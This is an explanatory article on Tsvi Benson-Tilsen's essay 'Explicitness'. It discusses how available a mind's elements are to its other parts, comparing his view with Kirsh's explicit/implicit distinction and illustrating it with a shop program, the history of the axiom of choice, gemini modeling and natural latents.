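# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Explicitness": explicit and inexplicit structure in minds

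## What the essay means by "explicit"

"Explicitness" is an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt (2023), about how far a concept, a skill or any other structure in a mind is available to the rest of that mind. He completed it on 3 March 2023 and crossposted it from his blog to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It reads like working notes, with one-line definitions, long bulleted lists of examples and short entries that compare explicitness with related ideas. He thanks Sam Eisenstat for related conversations and warns near the top that the ideas "require more explication". The form probably reflects a method of analysing concepts that he described six months later in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023). In that method, one collects examples, intuitions and inconsistencies around a word, and stops once the word can help with analysing its neighbours, well before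 anyone fully understands it.

### Elements and their availability

Benson-Tilsen's definition of "explicit" depends on the word "element", which he had introduced a year earlier in *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (2022). There he defines an element of a mind as anything that combines with other things to constitute the mind, at any level of description. He gives nearly ninety kinds of examples, including concepts, skills, memories, emotions, plans and control systems. He uses "structure" as a mass noun for the same things. The definition is deliberately loose, and he concedes that "element" is not really a type, since it makes sense to say that someone created a skill but much less sense to say that someone created a proposition. He defines a mind as whatever such elements make up, so the two terms are defined by each other. In "Explicitness" he applies these terms to human beings,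 and by extension to computer code and genes.

An element is explicit when it is "available to relate to other elements when suitable", so that elements with good reason to relate to each other can do so. Benson-Tilsen calls such structure "out-folded" and lists ten ways it is available: it is visible, applicable, informative, copyable, tunable, directable, modifiable, predictable, combinable and interoperable.

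A commuter's knowledge of the way home illustrates some of these. The knowledge is visible if she can picture the route and notice that it passes a pharmacy. It is copyable if she can reuse the part up to the bridge when planning a trip elsewhere, and modifiable if she can replace one closed street without relearning the rest. It is combinable if she can use it with the bus timetable to work out when to leave. Someone who gets home purely by habit may arrive just as reliably, but the rest of her mind can do little of this with her knowledge of the route.

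The phrase "when suitable" is important here, but the essay doesn't define it separately. The closest explanation is in a companion piece, *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022), where Benson-Tilsen asks how far a mind connects its elements with one another "when that would be useful". He imagines a person holding an object that is heavier on one side. The person's muscles adjust to the uneven weight and keep the object from turning and slipping. Later the same person, going by the object's symmetrical look, pushes it too far over the edge of a table, and it falls. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be inaccurate to say simply that the person did or didn't know about the weight, because the knowledge was at work in one context and absent from another where it would have helped. His more extreme example is the genome, which contains a map of the adult body in the sense that it determines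 which organs grow where, yet nobody is born knowing what a spleen is. The body uses the map to build itself, but most of the map never reaches the brain.

### The usual distinction

Researchers who study the mind normally call knowledge explicit if a person can bring it to consciousness and put it into words when asked, and implicit if they can't. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (2009) sets out this standard distinction in *Knowledge, Explicit vs Implicit*. He cites Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who argued in the 1960s that people usually know more than they can say. One of Kirsh's examples is flipping a fried egg. A cook can name a few things to watch for, but is also guided by the feel of the spatula against the egg, which the cook can't describe and may not notice attending to.

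Kirsh argues that the verbal test wrongly excludes some explicit knowledge by tying it to language. Some people can recall a telephone number only with the phone in hand, and a dancer may remember a step well but be able to convey it only by dancing it. Benson-Tilsen's definition avoids this problem because it mentions neither language nor consciousness. It treats the faculty of speech as one more part of the mind to which an element may or may not be available.

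### Knowing the words and little else

Benson-Tilsen addresses a problem with this view. If implicit knowledge is just knowledge that has not yet become fully explicit, it should be impossible to have explicit knowledge without the implicit kind. Yet people seem to do so all the time, and he gives three examples.

He makes up a password for his computer and can recite it at once, but he cannot yet type it quickly and without thinking. Similarly, someone tells him that he can peel an orange without constantly restarting if he keeps the loose peel tangent to the fruit, because bending it too far makes it snap off. He can now put the idea into words, but he doesn't yet have the skill.

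The last example is a formula from topology, the Lefschetz number. It concerns a continuous map f that sends every point of a space to some point of the same space. Topologists attach to the space a series of vector spaces, called homology groups, one for each dimension. Roughly speaking, they record the separate pieces of the space in dimension 0, its loops around holes in dimension 1, its enclosed cavities in dimension 2, and so on upward. The map f acts on each of them as a matrix, and each matrix has a trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Writing t₀, t₁, t₂ for the traces in dimensions 0, 1, 2, the Lefschetz number is

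Λ(f) = t₀ − t₁ + t₂ − t₃ + …

Benson-Tilsen can define every term in this formula but reports that he still doesn't "really know what the expression means". In particular, he would not arrive unaided at the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem, which is the main reason to care about Λ(f). For a large class of spaces, the theorem guarantees that if Λ(f) is not zero, f has a fixed point, meaning a point that it leaves where it was. A solid disc is in one piece and has no holes, so t₀ is 1 and the other traces are 0 for every continuous map of the disc to itself. Λ(f) is therefore 1, and every such map has a fixed point. A quarter turn of a circle moves every point, and its Λ(f) is 1 − 1 = 0. Leaving every point of the circle in place also gives 1 − 1 = 0, so a value of zero doesn't show whether a map has a fixed point. When people talk about getting some intuition for a formula, they usually mean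 doing a few calculations like these. Benson-Tilsen counts them as more explicitizing, his word for making an element more explicit.

He classes all three cases as "undifferentiated examples of partial inexplicitness". The reason is easiest to see with Kirsh's cook alongside them.

| Element | Readily available to | Not yet available to |
|---|---|---|
| A newly invented password | recall and speech | the habits that move the fingers |
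| Advice on peeling an orange | speech and reasoning about the peel | the hands |
| The Lefschetz formula | the definitions of its terms | worked examples, the fixed-point theorem, most other mathematics |
| How to flip an egg | the hands | speech |

In every row, an element reaches some parts of the mind but not others that could use it. People ordinarily call the egg-flipping implicit and the other three explicit because they consider only whether speech is in the middle column. On Benson-Tilsen's account, implicit understanding is not a separate substance that the cook has and the orange-peeler lacks.

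Benson-Tilsen tentatively explains why the ordinary distinction between explicit and implicit seems so natural. Ways of being explicit may imply one another, so that an element explicit in one way is usually explicit in another as well. For example, someone who can teach a dance step, vary it and fit it to new music can almost always perform it, but many people can perform a step without being able to do the rest. Performing the step is implied by most other ways of having it, but implies few of them. He suggests that what people call implicit knowledge is an element that a mind has in this undemanding way.

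In the password, orange and formula examples, someone can state a thing without being able to use it, though the first ought to imply the second. Benson-Tilsen says the learner got the understanding "in the wrong order". This can easily happen when people learn from others. Somebody works through examples, arrives at a formula that is fully explicit for them, and passes on the formula without the examples. But a mathematician working alone can also reach a simple formula by pure algebra and make sense of it only afterwards, and it is unclear whether that order is wrong. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the everyday categories are rough tools for guessing which tasks a piece of knowledge will be useful for.

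This explains a good part of the ordinary usage, but the implications are weaker than they first look. Benson-Tilsen admits that the implications are vague about their assumptions. People also often receive a formula before they understand it, as happens in much classroom teaching. The rule that statable knowledge is usable knowledge may hold fairly well for what people work out for themselves, but it holds much less well for what others tell them, which makes up a great deal of human knowledge.

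### Logical implication and explication

Logicians use "implicit" more narrowly, for a proposition that follows from a set of propositions but isn't in the set. For example, "Bob is a bachelor" leaves it implicit that Bob is unmarried, and "this number is divisible by four" leaves it implicit that the number is even. Benson-Tilsen counts these cases as inexplicitness too, because having the missing proposition would allow further steps of thought. Deduction can supply that proposition, but it can't put egg-flipping into words, so the category covers deficits with quite different remedies.

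Kirsh considers that mixture a defect in the current concept of implicit knowledge. People can reach many consequences of their beliefs if they have time to reflect, but no amount of reflection gives them access to other supposedly implicit knowledge, such as the grammar of their native language on Noam Chomsky's view. Kirsh finds it odd to call both implicit. Benson-Tilsen can reply that his term refers only to a lack, without specifying how, or whether, a mind can remedy it. He needs the qualifier "when suitable" to limit the category, since any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences and nearly all of them are useless.

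Explication is a narrower idea still. It is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful and simple, all of which are matters of degree. For example, scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and Carnap split this into two claims. One is that the hypothesis's probability given the evidence exceeds some threshold. The other is that the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability. Separating them removed a paradox in which every statement seemed to confirm every other, and connected the concept to the mathematics of probability.

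Benson-Tilsen treats explication as one kind of explicitizing. Storing a fact in memory is another kind, which makes the fact available later without making any concept more exact. His warning that explicitness needs "more explication" fits Carnap's scheme well. Carnap wanted examples and informal remarks to clarify the old concept before anyone replaced it. "Explicitness" does much of this preliminary work but doesn't yet propose an exact replacement.

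### Degrees

Explicitness comes in degrees, and what a mind does not know at all is maximally inexplicit for it. Benson-Tilsen claims that "explicitnesses correlate with explicitnesses", meaning that making an element available to one other element tends to make it available to several more. This is plausible for the commuter, who may write down her street names for a visitor and then find that she can also follow traffic reports. But he gives no argument for the claim, and the password and the orange both show one kind of availability without another. Benson-Tilsen (2023) gives another such example in *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, published two months earlier. People can easily adjust individual motions in unlocking their front door if the keys move to a different spot, but those who have never tried to describe the motions find it hard. The correlation could still hold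 as a general tendency, but one kind of availability doesn't guarantee the others.

He also mentions a possible measure, "proportional explicitness", which is the proportion of a mind's elements to which a given element is available. He thinks it might never approach 1, even in a mind that keeps improving. Such a mind may keep acquiring what he calls parasystemic novelty, which is new structure whose parts are closely connected to each other but only loosely connected to everything else, like a scientific jargon within a language. There would then always be regions of the mind to which a given element is not readily available.

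Suppose a mind has 100 elements besides some element E. E is available to 20 of them, all among the 25 that have good reason to relate to it. Proportional explicitness is 20/100, or 0.2, which makes E look mostly hidden. But the definition includes the words "when suitable", which suggests dividing by 25 instead, giving 0.8. If the mind then learns 100 more things that have nothing to do with E, the proportional figure drops to 0.1 while the other stays at 0.8. In the original mind, making E available to all 100 elements would raise the proportional figure to 1, although 75 of them have no good reason to relate to it. The 0.8 is closer to what the definition describes, and it need not be a flaw if proportional explicitness doesn't approach 1.

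But calculating the 0.8 requires counting the 25, and the essay doesn't explain how to do that or which tasks a connection must be useful for. If only the mind's present tasks matter, a person who will never do topology has no reason to connect the Lefschetz formula with anything, so the formula satisfies the definition trivially. If every task the mind might one day take up matters, the 25 could grow without limit. It is also unclear whether the mind itself must be able to recognise the good reason or whether an onlooker's judgement is enough, as it seems to be when the lopsided object slides off the table.

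Even with an agreed count, a single number doesn't show whether someone can report the information or only act on it, which the usual distinction does. Kirsh describes blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can often tell whether a stimulus is present while sincerely reporting that they see nothing. Their information might score 0.2, and so might a formula that a student can recite but not use. Anyone deciding whether to question these people or watch them would want to know which kind of information each has.

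The number also omits how hard each element is to reach. Kirsh proposes grading explicitness by how much computation a particular creature needs to extract the information, so "fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit way of writing 5 than the numeral is. A record of which elements E can reach, and how hard each is to reach, would preserve both differences. Benson-Tilsen's talk of being explicit in one manner or another is compatible with such a record, though he does not draw one up.

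## How structure gains and loses explicitness

A record of that kind would need regular updating, because the set of elements that E can reach changes as a mind learns, reorganises and forgets. Benson-Tilsen calls gains in explicitness "explicitizing" and losses "inexplicitizing". He lists thirteen explicitizing processes, many of which overlap. Most of them involve naming, indexing, drawing an analogy or separating.

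Once a person has a word for an idea, each brings the other to mind. Someone may notice that she regrets things she agrees to late at night, and separately that she overspends online after midnight. If she calls both "tired decisions", what she learned in one setting can come to mind in the other. Describing an idea in a sentence also breaks it into familiar words, so anything in her mind that already works with those words can work with the idea.

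Indexing makes elements easier to find and compare. Someone whose notes on eight flats are scattered across eight messages has every rent but can't easily see which is lowest. If she puts the notes in a spreadsheet, she can see the lowest rent and which landlord never mentioned a deposit, though the spreadsheet adds no facts about the flats. Benson-Tilsen similarly says that an index performs no outside task by itself but makes other operations feasible.

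An analogy carries understanding between two contexts. In the coherence essay, Benson-Tilsen asks whether someone who can picture undoing a stretch or a rotation will therefore know how to solve a linear equation. The equations 2x = 6 and 3y = 12 describe a point that lands on (6, 12) when the plane stretches twofold sideways and threefold upwards. Undoing the stretch takes (6, 12) back to (3, 4), the solution. A student who sees this can also see that some systems of equations have no single solution because a map that flattens the plane onto a line can't be undone.

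Separating lets a mind use or change one thing without disturbing another. One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is a gene that affects several traits. A mutation in such a gene may improve one trait and harm another, so natural selection can't easily improve either. If the gene is duplicated and the copies come to act in different parts of the body, a mutation can change one trait alone.

### One function and three tasks

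Separation matters in computer code for similar reasons. Suppose a shop's program has a function, *total*, that adds up a list of prices. Given 10, 20 and 30, it returns 60. The owner now also needs totals with 10% tax, which come to 66 for the same list. A programmer in a hurry adds a required tax rate to the existing function:

    total(prices, rate) = (sum of prices) × (1 + rate)

A more careful programmer writes two functions:

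    subtotal(prices) = sum of prices
    add_tax(amount, rate) = amount × (1 + rate)

Later the owner asks for the average price.

| Task | Hack | Clean split |
|---|---|---|
| Sum: 60 | total(prices, 0) | subtotal(prices) |
| Sum with tax: 66 | total(prices, 10%) | add_tax(subtotal(prices), 10%) |
| Average price: 20 | total(prices, 0) ÷ 3 | subtotal(prices) ÷ 3 |

The hacked version can produce the average, but only if the programmer supplies a tax rate, which has nothing to do with averages. She has to look inside the function to learn that a rate of 0 switches the tax off. If she leaves the rate at 10%, she gets 22. Reading this function takes seconds, but reading one several hundred lines long could take her longer than writing a new sum. Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of hack inexplicitizing. The old sum is still inside the new function, but other code can no longer call it alone.

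Minds lose explicitness in similar ways. Benson-Tilsen reports that after enough practice he could type his new computer password without thinking but had mostly forgotten how to say it.

### Possession and coherence

Benson-Tilsen says that a mind possesses an element to the extent that it can do the tasks that the element enables in some mind. A human brain possesses the structure of neurons because it uses neurons for their ordinary functions, even if its owner has never heard of them. Both versions of the shop's program can produce 60 and 66, so for those two tasks they possess the idea of a sum equally. They differ in explicitness, which becomes apparent with the third task.

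The definition alone doesn't quite imply that the two programs possess the sum equally. "Some mind" could include one that already uses sums to work out averages, and then the average would count towards possession from the start. In his explanation, Benson-Tilsen narrows the definition to tasks that are fairly easy for a mind once it has the element, and compares them to low-hanging fruit. Full explicitness also prepares a mind for tasks that require changes to other elements or become relevant only in new contexts. The two programs do possess the sum equally under the narrower definition, but somebody has to decide which tasks count as easy.

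Coherence means that elements actually work together, whereas explicitness is how feasible it is for them to do so. When the checkout calls *subtotal* and passes the result to *add_tax*, the program is coherent in that respect. An average-price page could also call *subtotal*, and that possibility is part of the function's explicitness even if nobody builds the page.

More coherence doesn't necessarily mean more explicitness overall. Coherence does imply explicitness in any single relation, since whatever happens must be possible. If the checkout is using the sum, the sum is available to the checkout. But suppose that, before the hack, a stock report, a budget and an average-price page would all benefit from the sum but don't yet use it. Each could call *total* with only a list of prices. After the hack, each would also have to supply a tax rate. The program now does two tasks instead of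 one, but none of the three other parts can use the plain sum as it stands. Benson-Tilsen says more cautiously that in such a case explicitness may "almost strictly" decrease while coherence increases.

The example also shows that "feasible" is vague. A programmer willing to read the code can still connect all three parts to the sum. If any amount of work were allowed, nearly everything in a program or a mind would be explicit, so the comparison needs some limit on effort. Kirsh's proposal to grade explicitness by the computation required would supply one.

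Benson-Tilsen also claims that possession approaches full explicitness as a mind grows, provided that all its elements change as suitable. He argues that explicitness makes every suitable use of an element available, that a coherent mind takes up the uses available to it, and that it therefore comes to possess the element in all those ways. This follows only for a mind that takes every worthwhile opportunity, which people often fail to do.

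In the coherence essay, Benson-Tilsen describes such misses as failures of "internal sharing of elements", adapting a phrase that people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had used about logical facts. Internal sharing means connecting elements wherever that would be useful. It failed in section one's example, where the lopsided object fell off the table although the same person's hand had balanced it earlier. Benson-Tilsen also gives the example of a toddler who can lift a toy car with one hand and still tries to climb into it. He views better sharing as both new capability and less waste.

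But an accident of this kind doesn't show whether explicitness or only coherence was missing. The weight may have been available only to the control of the grip, or the person may have been able to recall it but didn't while reaching for the table. Someone could find out by asking, just before the push, which side was heavier. A correct answer would show that the knowledge was available to speech and the person had failed to use it, while a wrong answer would suggest that only the control of the grip had access to it.

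### The axiom of choice

Benson-Tilsen's main historical case comes from set theory. The axiom of choice states that for any collection of nonempty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. Blass and Kulshreshtha (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice*, retell Bertrand Russell's illustration of a rich man with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. His butler can pick a shoe from every pair by always taking the left one. The two socks in a pair are indistinguishable, so no such rule exists for them, and only the axiom guarantees a selection. The ordinary axioms of set theory are enough for finitely many pairs.

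Mathematicians can make such choices without noticing. Analysts define continuity of a function g at a point x in two ways. On the first definition, g(y) is as close as anyone likes to g(x) whenever y is close enough to x. On the second, whenever a sequence of points approaches x, the values of g at those points approach g(x). To prove that the second implies the first, suppose the first fails. Then there is some fixed gap such that, however close to x we look, there are points where g differs from g(x) by at least that gap. For each of the distances 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, choose one such point within that distance of x. The chosen points approach x, but the values of g at them don't approach g(x), so the second definition fails too. This proof makes infinitely many choices, one for each distance, and gives no rule for making them.

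Benson-Tilsen quotes the historian Gregory Moore, who found that after Georg Cantor made choices of this kind, others increasingly did so "without remarking that an important but hidden assumption was involved". In the conclusion to his history of the axiom, Moore (1982) writes of assumptions with "varying degrees of explicitness", which is close to Benson-Tilsen's view.

According to Ageron's *L'autre axiome du choix* (2002), members of Giuseppe Peano's circle in Turin began to detect the suspicious reasoning in earlier work from 1890. One of them, Rodolfo Bettazzi, wrote in 1896 that choosing arbitrarily from infinitely many sets didn't seem rigorous unless one accepted a postulate that permitted it. He thought it unwise to accept one, and Peano left it out of his compendium of mathematics. Ernst Zermelo stated the principle in 1904, recommended using it everywhere without hesitation, and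 used it to prove that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which each nonempty subset has a first member. The distinction between explicitness and coherence describes this history better than a simple story of discovery does. Bettazzi had put the assumption into words, so others could have studied its consequences, but large-scale work on them began only after Zermelo had used it to prove something important.

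Critics objected strongly to Zermelo's proof, chiefly because the axiom states that a selection exists without giving a way to make it. Blass and Kulshreshtha point out that many of these critics had relied on the axiom in their own work. Zermelo replied in 1908 by setting out the other assumptions behind his proof, so the dispute over one hidden assumption made several others explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* describes these as the first explicit axiom system for set theory.

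Mathematicians could now ask which theorems need the axiom of choice. To find out, they assume a theorem and try to derive the axiom from it using only the other axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) explains. They can do this with the theorem that, of any two sets, one is at least as large as the other, so that theorem and the axiom are equivalent. The equivalence is informative because Kurt Gödel showed that the other axioms, if consistent, cannot disprove the axiom of choice, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either. The same entry distinguishes such work from reverse mathematics proper, which deals with structures that sets of natural numbers can represent, so Benson-Tilsen speaks only of a "reverse-mathematical spirit".

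The answers vary a good deal from one theorem to another, as three examples from Blass and Kulshreshtha show:

| Theorem | How much choice it needs |
|---|---|
| Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence | None: a rule can always take the earliest suitable term |
| The two definitions of continuity at a point agree | Choices from a countable collection of sets of real numbers |
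| Every vector space has a basis | The full axiom |

All three proofs can use the word "choose", and before anyone had stated the axiom, mathematicians had little reason to treat them differently. Once the assumption is separate from the proofs that use it, a mathematician can remove it and see what still works. This resembles the clean split in the shop's program.

Benson-Tilsen adds that reactions against the axiom contributed to intuitionism, the school founded by L. E. J. Brouwer that rejects the general law that every statement is either true or false. Ageron's history supports a loose connection. In 1905 Henri Lebesgue went further than Zermelo's other critics and doubted whether one can always choose an element even from a single nonempty set. Ageron shows that this choice is equivalent to the law of excluded middle, "P or not P". The argument uses a set that contains 0 exactly when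 "P or not P" holds, and contains nothing else. The set can't be empty, because then both P and its negation would fail, a contradiction. If every nonempty set has an element, 0 must be in this one, and "P or not P" holds. But Brouwer never argued this way and rejected the kind of set the argument requires. Ageron thinks one can see Brouwer as extending Lebesgue's criticism, but this doesn't show that the criticism led him to intuitionism.

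Group theory is a shorter example of the same process. Évariste Galois studied permutations of the roots of polynomial equations, and Felix Klein studied transformations of geometric spaces. The general theory of groups described what the two had in common, so one theorem could apply to both. Benson-Tilsen (2023) adds in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* that nobody could easily have inferred the later theory from either precursor alone.

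### New structure

New structure usually starts out inexplicit, but some kinds are much harder to make explicit than others. In his essay on novelty, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes four kinds of new structure by how they relate to the mind that acquires them. He treats the kinds as overlapping and illustrates them with languages and computer programs.

| Kind of novelty | Relation to what is already there | In a language | In a program |
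|---|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | Fits in as existing parts do | A new word | A new function |
| Diasystemic | Consists of coordinated changes to many parts | A change in grammar | A rewrite in a different style |
| Parasystemic | Closely connected within itself, loosely to the rest | A scientific jargon | An outside library |
| Ectosystemic | Barely connected at all | An encounter with a foreign language | An exchange with a separate system |

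Benson-Tilsen's example of diasystemic novelty in mathematics is the move from algebra in words to algebra in symbols. Someone who learns to write "x² + 10x = 39" for "a square and ten of its roots make thirty-nine" also reads problems differently, checks her work differently and can rearrange an equation without thinking about what x stands for.

In the novelty essay, Benson-Tilsen suggests that diasystemic novelty tends to be inexplicit "maybe" because it is bigger, and because people don't notice it, just as fish don't notice water. "Explicitness" gives fuller reasons. A diasystemic element is relevant to much of the mind, so it needs many connections before it is fully explicit. It doesn't fit the existing ways of connecting things, so it can't use them. Because it relates to so many other elements, changing it for one purpose may spoil it for another, as with the gene that affects several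 traits.

These reasons follow fairly directly from the definition, but the first supports less than it might seem to, because an element can be far from fully explicit and still be very widely available. Suppose a diasystemic element is relevant to 1,000 others and available to 200 of them, while a minor skill is relevant to 5 and available to 4. The diasystemic element is 20% explicit and the skill is 80% explicit, yet the diasystemic element is available to fifty times as many elements. Benson-Tilsen also gives an exception, which is that some people first meet functional programming, a style of writing code, as a stated idea and then deliberately change their habits to match. His claim is therefore about a tendency, and he supports it with reasons and examples but no survey of cases.

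Diasystemic novelty also makes older structure less explicit, at least for a time. Suppose the shop begins to sell abroad, so that every price needs a currency and a tax category. The *subtotal* function, until now the more explicit design, can no longer add up a mixed list, because euros and dollars can't be added without conversion. Every part of the program that used it must wait for a new version. Benson-Tilsen's human example is a person who resolves to stop lying to himself. He may previously have finished long projects by convincing himself that success was certain, a belief that kept him working and so made success more likely. That belief connected his planning to his later effort, and once he gives it up, he needs another way to connect them.

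### Dark matter and generators

Benson-Tilsen uses "dark matter" to mean structure that is inexplicit but known to exist from its visible effects. In his example, an outsider listening to set theorists may follow some of their reasoning and confirm that their proofs are correct and far from obvious. The outsider can infer that intuitions of some kind guided the set theorists, without knowing what those intuitions are. He argues that dark matter can't be wholly inexplicit, because then a mind would not possess it and it would have no effects to observe.

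The effects of dark matter are strong evidence that some structure exists, but many different structures could produce the same effects. A customer who sees the prices 10, 20 and 30 become 66 can infer that something in the program adds and something applies tax. She can't tell whether the programmer used the hack or the clean split. The program might even tax each item before adding, since 11 + 22 + 33 is also 66.

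Benson-Tilsen suspects that generators, the elements that produce a mind's capabilities, leave a lot of inexplicitness compared with other elements. Whatever allows people to form new concepts would be a generator. He doesn't know why this would be so, but he offers four possible explanations. Generators may be more potent, so that more remains to be gained from them. They may be more complex. They may not really exist. Or the process that designed the mind may have created them, in which case they aren't "spoken in the same language" as the mind. For humans that process was evolution, and he thinks some human generators may make sense only as part of evolutionary history, so that people don't possess them unless they discover them by reasoning.

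The explanations are hard to reconcile. If generators don't exist, there is nothing for potency or complexity to explain, and the question becomes why people believe in them. The evolutionary explanation is the most specific, but it would apply equally to the reflex of blinking when something approaches, which generates no new capabilities. It may therefore explain why inborn structure is hard to make explicit, but nothing particular to generators. A week later, in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen states without the earlier hedge that generators especially tend to be inexplicit, and cites "Explicitness" for the related claim that novelty in general starts out inexplicit. The later essay adds no new evidence about generators, so the claim about them is still best read as a conjecture.

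## Why explicit structure is easier for another mind to understand

An outsider can't observe the set theorists' intuitions directly, only their effects. Benson-Tilsen argues that outsiders understand such structure better when it is more explicit. He has to argue for this because his definition of explicitness concerns only how elements relate within a single mind.

### From one mind to another

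When a mind M makes an element E more explicit, E can by definition relate to more elements of M. Elements that become available in one way tend to become available in others, so E can usually also relate to more elements of a second mind, M′. This gives M′ more of what Benson-Tilsen calls "surface area" for understanding E.

The step from M to M′ is the weak one, because Benson-Tilsen extends a claim about a single mind to other minds without further argument. The extension works well when M makes E explicit in terms that both minds share. For example, Benson-Tilsen mentions the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who has distilled set theorists' intuitions and written them down. Her readers already know most of the words she uses, so those words link the intuitions to something familiar. Private terms don't help other minds in this way. Someone who marks her spice jars with a code of coloured dots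 can find the cumin faster, but her guests can't. This is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's claim, which is only about a tendency, but it suggests that the tendency depends on how much the two minds already have in common.

Benson-Tilsen allows one exception. If the languages in which two minds think never stop diverging, making E explicit in one mind may not help the other understand it. The two minds would then be in different "cognitive realms", an idea he set out in *Are there cognitive realms?* (2022). A realm is a mode of thinking that has no limit on what it can come to understand and that differs fundamentally and throughout from other such modes. In his essay on novelty, he describes a move from one realm to another as an extreme case of diasystemic novelty.

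Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know whether realms exist. One reason to expect them is that the elements of a mind adapt to each other. If most of a program's functions leave their inputs unchanged, a function that alters its input will cause errors in the rest, so programmers avoid writing one and the program's style becomes more entrenched. Mixing two styles may also be worse than keeping either. He compares this to the card game Magic: The Gathering, where combining halves of two excellent decks usually makes a poor one. But every mind faces the same limits on what it can infer from evidence and how fast it can compute, which should push minds towards similar solutions. Any structure may also take the same form in every mind that understands it well enough. Either way, the exception matters little for two people who share a language and most of their biology.

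### Alice's Cheerios

*Gemini modeling* (2022) introduced a way of understanding another mind, and Benson-Tilsen makes a further claim about it in "Explicitness". In his example, Alice usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs and doesn't get out a bowl or go to the cupboard. Then she notices green bananas on the counter, fetches a bowl, a spoon and milk, and takes a box of Cheerios from the cupboard. Benson-Tilsen explains that she had thought the Cheerios were finished, inferred from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that there were Cheerios after all.

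Someone who explains Alice's behaviour in this way uses the proposition "There are Cheerios in the cupboard" in her own thinking, where it has roughly the same grammar and the same implications as for Alice. Benson-Tilsen calls modelling something by having another instance of it in oneself "gemini modeling", after the Latin for "twins".

A person who predicts where a tree will fall represents its height, shape and weight, but nothing in her mind is another instance of the tree. To find out whether termites have hollowed out the trunk, she has to go back and look. By contrast, she can work out much of what follows from there being Cheerios in the cupboard without watching Alice any further.

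In reply to a commenter, Benson-Tilsen explains that the twin must play the same role in its new setting as the original and lead to the same place on further investigation. Sharing a list of connections with the original isn't enough. He compares this to a gene. A machine that copies DNA can hold the right sequence, but there the gene does little of what makes it a gene. In a mouse embryo, other genes can switch it on and off, and its protein can affect the animal's body.

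Benson-Tilsen accepts that a much better model of the tree would blur the difference between gemini modeling and merely accurate modeling, but he thinks this difference also explains why such a model is hard to build. What happens to a tree depends on countless details of its surroundings, whereas the meaning of Alice's belief depends mostly on a mental context that other people also have.

But an observer with the right kind of twin may still have the wrong twin. A commenter assumed that Alice had wanted a banana, seen that the bananas weren't ripe and settled for Cheerios. Benson-Tilsen called this a reasonable interpretation. Both explanations attribute beliefs to Alice that the observer can also hold, and her behaviour fits either.

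### Is the field of relations the same for every mind?

In "Explicitness", Benson-Tilsen argues that making an element E more explicit in a mind M tends to make E easier for another mind to gemini model. As E becomes more explicit, it can relate in M to more of the total field of elements it could possibly relate to. He calls this field "canonical", meaning that it doesn't depend on the particular mind, so many minds share it. If E reaches only a small part of the field in each mind, it may reach different parts and so behave differently. Giving E access to more of the field removes this one cause of difference.

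Suppose, for illustration, that only 100 elements could ever relate to E, and that they are the same 100 for every mind. If E relates to 30 of them in M and 30 in M′, the two sets may not overlap. If it relates to 80 in each, the sets must share at least 60. If E becomes more explicit only in M, relating to 80 elements there and still 30 in M′, they must share at least 10.

The argument therefore depends on the 100 being the same for both minds, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't defend this in "Explicitness". He comes closest in *The thingness of things* (2022), where he describes a thing as a dense knot of references in which further investigation keeps finding more connections. One item refers to another if minds that think about the first soon think about the second. The number seven is an example of a thing, since counting apples, adding and doing algebra all lead back to it. He dislikes how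 subjective this makes things seem, and suggests speaking of where "minds in general" are led. But that assumes minds in general are led to the same places, which is what the argument needs to establish. A commenter on that essay denied that they are, arguing that every abstraction depends on how the minds that make it are organised and seems natural only because people assume other minds are like their own.

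*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a related mathematical result about two agents who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with its own variable, called a latent. Once an agent knows its latent's value, X₁ gives it no further information about X₂. The paper examines when one agent can be certain that the other's latent determines its own, whatever latent the other uses.

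This holds exactly when the agent could also work out its latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Any such latent is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and anything that fully explains their connection must contain it. The condition is also necessary, because the other agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets the condition "natural". For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural for two well-separated portions of the gas. The temperature can be worked out from either portion, and once it is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about the other.

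Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, Northam and Southam, and the towns have the same weather on three days out of four. Carla treats Northam's weather as basic and expects Southam's to match it three times in four. Dev does the reverse. They agree on the probability of every combination, but knowing Dev's variable doesn't determine Carla's, since the towns differ on a quarter of days. No other variable would solve this, because all four combinations of wet and dry occur. Only something that never varies could be learned with certainty from either town's weather alone, and that can't explain why their weather tends to match.

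This shows that two minds can predict equally well without having equivalent concepts. But it doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen's premise. Carla and Dev can both observe both towns, so each could learn the other's way of thinking, and both ways could belong to one total field. The premise is easiest to defend if the field includes everything that any mind could ever connect with E. But the larger the field, the further real minds are from covering it, and in the arithmetic above, overlap is certain only if the two figures add up to more than 100. Benson-Tilsen himself thinks an element may never become available to nearly all of even one mind.

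There is better evidence that human beings share common ground. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. The argument from canonicity is most convincing for minds and subjects of this kind.

### Telling the truth about an element

Alice's observer could also ask her. Benson-Tilsen notes that if an element of her mind is very explicit, she can report honestly how it affects her thinking, or lie about it. If it is very inexplicit, she can do neither, because its effects aren't available for her to express. She can't reveal them even if she intends to reveal everything relevant.

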